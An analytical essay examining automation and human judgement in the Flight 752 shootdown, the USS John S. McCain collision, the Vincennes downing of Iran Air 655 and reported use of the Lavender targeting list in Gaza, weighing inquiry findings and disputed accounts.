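Iran had raised its air-defence alert level at about 4 a.m. and given the military responsibility for authorising departures, World of Aviation reported, and Flight 752 received that authorisation at 6.10. The armed forces therefore knew that an airliner was about to take off, but that knowledge either did not reach the air-defence crew or did not influence them. It would have helped them judge what they had detected, because with the airport open, a new track nearby was much more likely to be a departing flight than an American missile.

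The final Iranian report, published in March 2021, attributed the shootdown to the unit's misidentification of the airliner as a "hostile target", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The first missile damaged the aircraft's systems. The second exploded 12 seconds later and probably did not affect it. If so, halting the engagement after the first launch would have been too late.

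### Doubts about the misalignment

Canada, which had lost citizens on the flight, set up its own forensic team. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, published by Global Affairs Canada, found Iran's explanation "significantly lacking in credibility". The team questioned how a unit on high alert could have become misaligned without anyone noticing, but it did not conclude that Iran had planned the shootdown.

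Iran maintained that the system had been on standby or inactive for over an hour. That would help explain why the crew noticed nothing wrong, since a radar that isn't tracking anything shows no flights in the wrong place. But the Canadian team thought the claim was inconsistent with Iran's repeated statements that its air defences were on high alert, and with the unit's readiness to fire. The team would not accept it without concrete proof.

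The team also questioned whether the move, which Iran dated to 4.54 a.m., would have misaligned the system. The distance was so short that the vehicle had probably driven it under its own power, and the team noted that systems of this type do not typically need recalibration after such a move. Iran's final report did not explain why this one had left the system misaligned.

SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes an anonymous senior Ukrainian official who found the misalignment account "not particularly credible" because Iran had given many versions of events and changed them too often.

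These are good reasons to withhold belief, but they do not show that the radar was correctly aligned. Crews sometimes wrongly leave equipment idle during alerts, and people make mistakes even in easy procedures. A witness who changes their story becomes less credible, but the change does not show which version is false. But Iran was investigating its own armed forces and controlled the physical evidence. An explanation that starts with a crew misaligning a radar was also more convenient for Iran's leaders than one that starts with their decision to keep the airspace open. Iran's report came from an official inquiry, but on this point it deserves less confidence than the RAF board's findings on the Tornado, which drew on witnesses from two countries.

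Whether Flight 752 is a case of deferring to an automated system therefore depends on whether the missile crew's radar was misaligned, which is disputed. If it was, as Iran says, the crew did not know the state of their radar and acted on what it showed, despite having correct data on the aircraft's height and speed and no confirmation from their superiors. If the radar was properly aligned, the crew misidentified an airliner on an accurate display. That error would be at least as serious, but it would have little to do with trusting a machine.

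### USS John S. McCain

The official record is much better for the collision between the American destroyer USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC on 21 August 2017. The US Navy, Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, all investigated it. The Singapore bureau published its findings in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* reports that ten sailors died and 48 were injured on the destroyer, and that nobody was hurt on the tanker.

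The destroyer was overtaking the Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. Its crew could control it from several consoles on the bridge, including the helm and, beside it, the lee helm. The captain had chosen backup manual mode, a less automated setting. Naval Technology reported that the crew used it because it gave them more intuitive control. But it also let one station take over steering without another's agreement. The computer-assisted modes had a safeguard against accidental takeovers.

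The NTSB's 27 findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, and the timeline in the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* give the following sequence:

1. At 5.19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was having trouble steering and adjusting speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to split the work, with the helmsman steering and the lee helmsman controlling the throttles.
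2. While transferring the throttles, somebody unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well.
3. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and believed that the steering had failed. He had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. Without it, the ship began turning to port (left), towards the tanker.
4. The lee helmsman carried out an order to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers were not "ganged", or linked, so he slowed only the port one. The starboard propeller was now pushing harder and turned the ship to port more quickly.
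5. The crew tried to regain control from aft steering, a separate station towards the stern. Somebody there briefly moved the rudders to port by mistake, which delayed the turn away.
6. At 5.24 the ships collided.

The steering had worked throughout, and the crew could have regained control of it by pressing an emergency override button on the bridge console. The NTSB thought that pressing it when the problem first appeared would probably have prevented the collision. According to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the board concluded that the watchkeepers could still have avoided the tanker half a minute before impact.

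The crew thought nobody had control of the steering, when the lee helm had it. They also thought they were slowing the whole ship, but they were reducing thrust on only one side. Each mistake would have made the other harder to diagnose, because a ship that keeps swinging to port after an order to slow down behaves much like one with a jammed rudder.

It is still unclear who transferred control of the steering. In a summary of the NTSB's analysis, Soule writes that both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch, a senior sailor on the bridge, said they had been trying to transfer only the throttles. The board thought the transfer had probably started at the lee helm. If both men were honest about what they did, the person who took control of the steering did not know he had it.

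### Screens, manuals and sleep

The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Task & Purpose quotes the board's reasoning about the throttles. The crew had to transfer control of each propeller shaft separately, which the board called "unnecessarily complex", and a touch screen gave the lee helmsman nothing to feel. With a pair of mechanical levers, he could have felt that only one was moving. The screen did show this, but he had to look for it at night, during an emergency. Nobody else was watching how he carried out his orders.

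The written instructions were also inadequate. The board found that the procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. The news organisation ProPublica found similar gaps in the Navy's manual when it tried to rebuild the console's displays, according to its *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The manual did not fully describe how to split steering and throttles between two stations in backup mode, and did not mention the button that linked the throttles, so even a diligent sailor might not have learned these two things, which mattered most that morning.

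The NTSB also concluded that training had not ensured that watchstanders could perform basic functions such as moving steering and throttle control between stations. Soule adds that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate such a transfer. The board found that the bridge crew, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued, which affected their awareness of the situation and their ability to respond. Fatigue makes a poor display more dangerous because a tired person is less likely to search several screens for an explanation they were never taught to expect.

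The inquiries agreed on most of these facts but emphasised different causes. The U.S. Navy attributed the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It criticised the captain for disregarding senior officers' advice to set a larger, specialised watch in good time. He later pleaded guilty to negligence, Professional Mariner reported. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to the poor training and procedures. It listed the bridge crew's loss of awareness, their failure to follow emergency procedures and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors.

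The NTSB's account explains more. The Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to operate the console during a loss of steering. It is hard to attribute a crew's failure mainly to complacency if they had never learned what to do. The captain was still responsible for reorganising the controls while close to other ships, which the NTSB agreed had increased the risk. *Machine Failing* goes back to how the Navy bought the software, and quotes the Navy's own criticism of designers who "add automation" without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment.

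According to gCaptain, the system had been in use for years before the accident without a major incident, because sailors found ways to make do with it. This record probably made the danger harder to notice. When a console confuses sailors and no other ships are nearby, they lose a minute and feel some embarrassment, and anyone who could change the console may never hear about it.

### Where the McCain fits

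The Navy used "complacency" to mean general slackness and overconfidence, and the inquiries do not show *automation* complacency. The crew made nearly the opposite mistake, because they believed that working equipment had broken. No computer had recommended a course or labelled a target, and nobody accepted a machine's judgement over their own. The crew came closest to deference in making two assumptions of the kind most people make whenever they use a machine: that transferring the throttles had moved only the throttles, and that an order to slow down would affect both propellers.

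The collision was a case of mode confusion with hardly any deference, so it would be misleading to count it as evidence that sailors trust automation too much. It passes the four tests on a literal reading, because the crew misunderstood what their equipment was doing, had the authority and the means to check it, and did not find out in time, and ten people died.

The case also suggests that less automation is not always safer. The captain chose backup manual mode, which gave his crew more direct control but removed the safeguard that might have prevented the accidental transfer. According to Naval Technology, the NTSB advised that destroyers with this system use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

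## Iran Air Flight 655, where the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them to attack, but the ship's Aegis air-defence system, then the most sophisticated in the world, recorded the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. People who warn against trusting machines too much nonetheless often cite the case.

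The best evidence comes from the American inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes of what the ship's sensors detected and which buttons most operators pressed. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf, so his report is more reliable on the sequence of events than on blame.

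### What the crew expected

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where American warships had been escorting tankers since 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. Revised rules of engagement then made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. When American and Iranian forces fought at sea in April 1988, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which airliners also used.

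On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, and commanders warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Standing orders required ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

Recent experience made an F-14 a reasonable guess. Fogarty lists F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas between 8 a.m. and noon, ship's time, on six of the previous eight days. Flight 655, which ran twice a week, was the only airliner due to leave before noon that day. American ships had issued 150 radio challenges in the month to 2 July, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews therefore had little experience of challenging airliners, although well over a thousand crossed the area each week.

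### Seven minutes

At about 9.15 a.m. the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. Captain Will Rogers took the ship towards them at high speed and opened fire at 9.43, after getting permission. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, says the ship had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. The admiral who gave permission did not know this.

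The airliner took off during this fight. The sequence below comes from Fogarty, with times converted to ship's time and distances in nautical miles.

1. At 9.47 Aegis detected Flight 655 at 47 miles and gave it track number 4474. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy".
2. At 9.48 the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and adopted 4131.
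3. At about 9.50 the sailor in charge of identification announced a possible F-14, because he had seen a military IFF code.
4. At 9.51 the Vincennes told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn it first. An officer near Rogers called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
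5. At 9.52 the aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.
6. At about 9.53.45, with the aircraft 15 miles away, the reports reaching Rogers changed. A petty officer called the tactical information coordinator began saying that it was descending.
7. At 9.54.05 Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

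Rogers knew of the possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and his own display was set to show the gunboats. At 9.50 a round had jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which threw books and equipment onto the floor of the command centre.

### The silence and the false code

The aircraft's failure to answer the radio counted heavily against it. Fogarty counts five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox counts seven and three. By either count the ship made most of its calls on the military frequency, although the task force had said in its briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Even if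 he was, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The airliner answered the ship's IFF queries throughout the flight with a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use. The military code came from somewhere else. The sailor in charge of identification was using a separate IFF display that picked up replies only from a selected area. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the listening area stayed over the airport, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground would have appeared on his display as if the airliner had sent it. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far.

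Fogarty could not identify the aircraft that sent the reply but suggested it was an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* objected that a C-130's signal differs from an F-14's, but that counts only against the C-130.

Like the controller who changed his GPS batteries at Shawali Kowt, the sailor made a mistake because he did not know what his equipment was reporting on. He could have found out by repeating the query with the listening area over the aircraft. The tactical information coordinator queried the track again and got only the civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes too, so this did not rule out an F-14.

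The published flight schedule could also have helped. The same sailor checked it when the track appeared but, Cox writes, found no matching flight. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a half-hour time difference and the airliner's departure 27 minutes behind schedule.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the report that the false code was not critical, because without it the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. But the task force commander gave the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement, and it shaped how the crew interpreted what followed.

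### What the tapes recorded

The main Aegis computer never linked the military code to the airliner, and it recorded the airliner climbing steadily. Testimony and statements from the crew of USS Sides supported both findings, but many of the Vincennes's crew remembered something different.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitudes crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
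| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | Various figures from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty noticed that this was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it was falling. Some witnesses had probably seen the figure then and later remembered it as the altitude at launch. This explains part of the testimony, but not why anyone reported a descent before the launch.

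The coordinator's reports of a descent are harder to study than the radar data. He spoke on an internal voice circuit that is not on Fogarty's list of recorded channels, so the only evidence of what he said is people's memories. Three other crew members supported his claim, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They arrived after the hearings had closed and proposed *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person who expects an event unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 on its way to attack, and he perceived a descent because an attacking fighter would descend.

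His behaviour gives this some support. He thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was weak and inexperienced, and took a leading role himself. He used every gap on the circuit to remind his superiors about the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, pointed out that the coordinator's own console would have shown the opposite of what he was reporting.

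But the timing doesn't fit this theory well. The coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 9.50, yet the altitude reports reaching Rogers were accurate until 9.53.45. Mounting stress might explain the delay. The theory is also hard to test, because it could explain almost any mistake that matched what the crew feared.

### Range mistaken for altitude

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's range, which others mistook for its altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his display.

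The numbers fit this explanation well. Crist wrote that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who mistook ranges in miles, such as "eleven, ten, nine", for altitudes in thousands of feet would get exactly that rate. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

This would also explain why the mistake came so late. At 20 miles the airliner was at about 10,000 feet, so its distance and altitude were hard to confuse. At 12 miles it was at 12,370 feet, and the two figures were almost the same. No recording can confirm the mix-up, but people often make this kind of slip under pressure.

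### What the displays left out

The large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. Operators had to read altitude from a smaller console display, which gave the current figure but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. In the last minute the airliner was climbing about 130 feet every five seconds. An operator could detect the climb only by watching the number for a while or remembering an earlier one.

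Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty wanted an option to display altitude on them.

Time reported critics' arguments that the Navy had not tested Aegis adequately and that the system did not suit the crowded Gulf. It also reported a congressional aide's view that the Navy had to protect the system. The Navy did have an interest in blaming people rather than an expensive new system. However, sailors on USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing, so the evidence for the climb does not come from Aegis alone.

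Psychologists warned the House Armed Services Committee that complicated equipment can isolate the people who most need to communicate, and that stress, poor communication and too much technical information can together cause serious errors of judgement (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

The displays help explain why nobody corrected the reports that the aircraft was descending, but not how those reports began. Crist thought one quick look at a console would have shown the altitude increasing. That is slightly unfair, since a single reading doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. But a reading close to 13,000 feet should still have surprised an officer who was hearing that the aircraft had dropped from 11,000.

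### The other track 4474

Another explanation depends on the airliner's first track number, 4474. After the Vincennes's computer replaced it with 4131, a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and someone told him it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but it described an American jet on its way to land on an aircraft carrier more than 100 miles away.

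Fogarty's own data offer some support for this. The tapes show the second 4474 flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet at about 9.52. The airliner never flew much faster than 380 knots before the missiles hit it, yet crew members remembered 445 or 450, and the Vincennes's report after the shootdown gave 445. Confusing range with altitude would not produce that speed. The operator who remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, and then descending, may also have been remembering the other aircraft.

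There are good reasons to doubt Cox's account. The exchange he describes is not in Fogarty's timeline. The tapes show one operator looking up the number 4474 for only five seconds, and it left the system 40 seconds later, before the reports of a descent, which Fogarty dates to after 9.53.45. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft on the data link shared the airliner's number during the engagement.

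That last finding does not rule out the mistake, because Rogers could have asked about the old number after another aircraft had received it. The tapes also did not record what Rogers and his two main advisers did at their own consoles. A more heavily redacted version of Fogarty's report omits the line about HMS Manchester reusing the number, so its readers could not properly assess this explanation.

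The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* reproduces the abstract of a 1992 thesis that sided with Rogers on the track number and the second aircraft. The thesis statistically analyzed Fogarty's report and the transcript of a Senate hearing, which is covered in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into the downing of an Iranian airliner* (1988). This method can reveal patterns in the testimony but can't recover what the tapes did not record.

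The second aircraft with track number 4474 is the best available explanation for the wrong speed, and confusion between range and altitude is the best explanation for the steady descent reported in the final seconds. Both may have happened. An operator's correct answer about the wrong aircraft could have led the crew to think the airliner was descending, and the falling range figures could then have seemed to confirm it.

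### Whether the crew trusted the machine

The crew did trust equipment when identifying the aircraft. A sailor believed a code on a display that was still receiving signals from the airport, and others accepted his announcement. If the story about track 4474 is true, Rogers also relied on accurate data without realising that they described another aircraft. These mistakes meet the criteria for a case because people misunderstood a machine's output, had the authority and at least some opportunity to check it, and acted on it.

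The crew did nearly the opposite on altitude. Rogers's principal adviser on air warfare had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these colleagues and considered them reliable. Rogers relied on this officer and did not usually read the console himself, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it.

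Nobody in the crew seems to have looked at the correct altitude and rejected it, so "distrust of Aegis" is too strong a description, and "algorithm aversion" is a poor one too. As Crowe noted, Aegis could not identify the aircraft's type, so it gave the crew no identification to reject. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of information.

How much the false altitude mattered is uncertain. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire before anyone told him about a descent, which supports Crowe. But he then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because he lacked evidence, and fired within about half a minute of hearing that it was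 descending. A correct report would at least have given him a reason to hesitate.

The evidence of deference to Aegis is better outside the Vincennes. Commander David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, thought the aircraft was a civilian airliner, Cox writes, but assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture and did not broadcast his view. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* also reports that he did not think the track behaved like a combat aircraft. Fogarty's timeline records only that he judged it not to be a threat, partly because of what an F-14 could do against ships. Fogarty also lists confidence in Aegis among the reasons the task force commander agreed to the engagement. Both men seem to have assumed that a crew with the best equipment would report what that equipment showed.

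### What less trust would have changed

Telling the Vincennes's operators to trust machines less would not have prevented these deaths. The officer advising Rogers was already giving more weight to voices than to his display, and a warning about machines would have made him even less likely to look at it. Doubt would have helped with the military code, but general suspicion of computers would not have been enough, because the sailor needed to know that his listening area did not follow the aircraft.

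Carlson might have spoken up if he had trusted Aegis less. It is unclear whether that would have prevented the shootdown, because Rogers had already heard that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

The inquiry's recommendations dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Fogarty proposed making the IFF listening area follow the selected track automatically and training operators in the strengths and weaknesses of each setting. Crowe wanted one of the senior air-warfare officers to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. On the Vincennes, that would have meant comparing the reported descent with the altitude shown on a console.

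The Pentagon was reluctant to punish anyone for not making that comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for passing on unverified information. Crist had imposed an administrative censure on someone whose name is redacted in the released papers. A memorandum from the defence secretary, included in another copy of Fogarty's report, directed Crist to withdraw the censure.

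## Approving people as targets from a machine-made list in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer reportedly approved dozens of people a day as targets from a software-generated list, spending about 20 seconds on each. On the Vincennes, several people spent minutes on one aircraft. The officer was short of time because the list was long and his superiors wanted more targets, not because a missile was flying towards him.

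An officer with dozens of targets to review, rather than one, can't ask what the evidence is for each and needs a question that takes seconds to answer. The officer will probably ask the same question about every name, so any mistake it can't reveal will get through every time, however carefully the officer asks it.

### How people got onto the list

Most of what is publicly known comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war described a program, also called Lavender, meant to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

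In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. Approving one was slow because an officer had to cross-check evidence of the man's role and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and it could not investigate tens of thousands of people by hand.

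The officers described roughly this process:

1. The army trained Lavender on data about known militants.
2. The software looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. The army set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.
5. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them to be correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name.
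6. An officer approved each name after a brief check.
7. Other software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when the person had entered the family home, and the air force bombed it.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak calls the scoring method "positive-unlabelled learning". The software starts with some confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Someone can resemble a militant for innocent reasons. Abraham's sources said Lavender had wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data had included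 civil defence workers, which would have made such mistakes more likely.

Four of the six officers put the number of people marked at about 37,000. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. On days when too few people scored highly enough, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

### Twenty seconds

B. said that he checked only whether the target was male. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's, so he apparently checked by listening. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His approval was still subject to a separate check on how many civilians the strike was likely to kill.

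B. thought most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to someone else. A voice check would catch the mistake if the phone had gone to his wife, but not if it had gone to his son, his brother or a stranger, because it didn't test whether a man was a militant.

Reading the evidence behind a score would be better, but it has limits too. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of such an attack, an analyst has three minutes to review the posts, contacts and journeys that raised a man's score, runs out of time and confirms the score. Even with more time, the review would not have been fully independent, because the system had selected and machine-translated the material.

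Two officers defended the process to Abraham. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" much more than a soldier whose friend had just been killed. He may have been right, but nobody has published an error rate for targets that grieving officers chose by hand. Another officer argued that a junior militant did not justify the work and that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target".

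The second argument is weaker than it sounds. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly one day for a hypothetical team of 20 officers working ten-hour shifts. The same team would need six months at an hour each, which was clearly impractical, but about 15 days at five minutes each. If a five-minute check caught only half the wrong names on a list with 10 per cent errors, an officer would remove one wrong name for every 20 checked. That would take 100 minutes, which is a short time to spend to avoid bombing the wrong person's home.

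### The arithmetic of the list

At an error rate of 10 per cent, a list of 37,000 names contains about 3,700 wrong ones. A check that tests only whether the target is male can catch an error only when the target is a woman. The table is based on the assumptions that the check never fails and that every woman on the list is there by mistake.

| Share of wrong names that lead to a woman | Caught | Missed | Error rate after the check |
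|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

Nobody has published the actual share of mistakes that the check caught. It may have caught very few, because male police officers, namesakes and brothers would all pass. Even in the most favourable row of the table, half of the mistakes remain.

The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The changing threshold is a bigger problem, because the staff presumably drew their sample at one setting, and Abraham does not report whether that setting produced 37,000 names. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the error rate should rise. If 10 per cent of 27,000 names were wrong, and a lower threshold added 10,000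 names of which 30 per cent were wrong, the list would contain 5,700 mistakes, or about 15 per cent.

The 10 per cent error rate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which one source called "a vague boundary". Reviewers could therefore have disagreed about whether selecting a police officer was a mistake. If the staff did not check whether the right person was holding the phone, the mistakes that B. thought most common would be additional to the 10 per cent.

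The error rate is high partly because militants are a small share of the population. Lavender had to mislabel only about one in 600 civilians to put 3,700 wrong names on the list. A developer could truthfully report that the software was right about more than 99.8 per cent of civilians, even though one name in ten on the list was wrong.

### From names to deaths

The figure of 3,700 is a count of names, not wrongful deaths, because some people on the list were never attacked and a strike could kill many people who were not on it.

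According to Abraham's sources, the army preferred to attack men marked as targets at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. For junior militants it preferred unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could destroy a whole building. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These practices endangered families even when the target had been correctly identified.

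Suppose, using invented figures, that the air force bombs 1,000 homes from the list, and each bomb kills the marked man and five civilians. If 10 per cent of the men are wrongly marked, 900 strikes kill 900 militants and 4,500 civilians. The other 100 strikes kill 600 civilians, including the wrongly marked men. A perfect check of every name would have prevented only those 600 of the 5,100 civilian deaths.

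Officers also told Abraham that the marked man was sometimes not in the house, because nobody had verified his location in real time. This was separate from the failure to check his identity.

Over-reliance on the list therefore probably explains a minority of the civilian deaths in these strikes, while the decisions to bomb homes and accept high civilian losses explain more. But those decisions would have led to far fewer strikes if officers had had to investigate each junior militant by hand. Ben Daniel makes this argument in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an opinion article for +972. He cites the military's own figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total covers all kinds of target, including buildings, which a separate system called The Gospel helped to select. He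 also argues that approving strikes one at a time hides their combined effect, because each may look defensible while nobody has to justify the total.

Some critics no longer attribute the deaths mainly to carelessness. In *‘NAZA’*, an introduction to their documentary of the same name, a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) conclude from interviews with 24 soldiers that the mass killing of civilians was intentional and that the presence of a marked man was often incidental. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that Israel denies this and says it has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties. If Abraham and Szor are right, better checking of the list would have mattered much less, because commanders who wanted a house destroyed could have approved the strike even if the name was wrong.

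### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejected the 2024 account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed militants whom it could attack. It denied using any AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and required a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

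The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of a military data-science centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The officer described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had a scoring tool of this kind, but not that officers approved its results in 20 seconds.

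The military replied again after *NAZA* premiered in September 2026. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reported the reply's seven points. The military said AI had "never independently selected targets", because authorised intelligence officers identified them and operational commanders decided whether to strike. It also said that no binding directive had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and that the film's interviewees had mostly seen only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process and were speculating about the rest. Two opinion articles made similar arguments. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argued that intelligence estimates informed decisions but were not decisions themselves, and Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into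 a blood libel*, questioned how much the witnesses knew first-hand.

This objection is fair for what intelligence officers say about the final decision to bomb, but weak for what they say about checking names, because the military itself says that identifying targets was the intelligence officers' job. Later reviewers may have weighed the expected civilian deaths carefully, but neither statement describes anyone else later checking whether the man was a militant.

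The replies also mostly describe rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate, since a directive can require an independent examination and an officer under pressure can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The military has published no approval times or error rates that would settle the matter.

The two sides are closer on permitted civilian deaths than they first appear. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, an article sympathetic to the military's case, reports that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. But it also says the military sometimes sets a formula for how many civilian deaths are acceptable per Hamas official, and adds that meeting the formula is never meant to bring automatic approval. The two sides still dispute how officers used such numbers.

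### How far the evidence goes

The claims about Lavender do not all have equal support.

| Claim | Public evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored people by their likeness to militants | Six officers; the 2023 lecture describes a similar tool | Denied in 2024 |
| About 37,000 people marked | Four officers | No such list of people to kill |
| About 10 per cent of names wrong | Officers' description of an unpublished sample | Not addressed in either statement |
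| 20 seconds each, checking only for a man | Mainly B. | Directives require independent verification |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted per junior militant | Two officers | No automatic authorisation |

The officers took a risk by speaking, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves, so they are less likely to have invented it. But readers can't tell which units they served in or how typical their work was. Not all of the film's 24 interviewees are new witnesses, because Abraham and Szor write that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. The same journalist therefore gathered both sets of interviews, and some of the six officers are probably among the 24.

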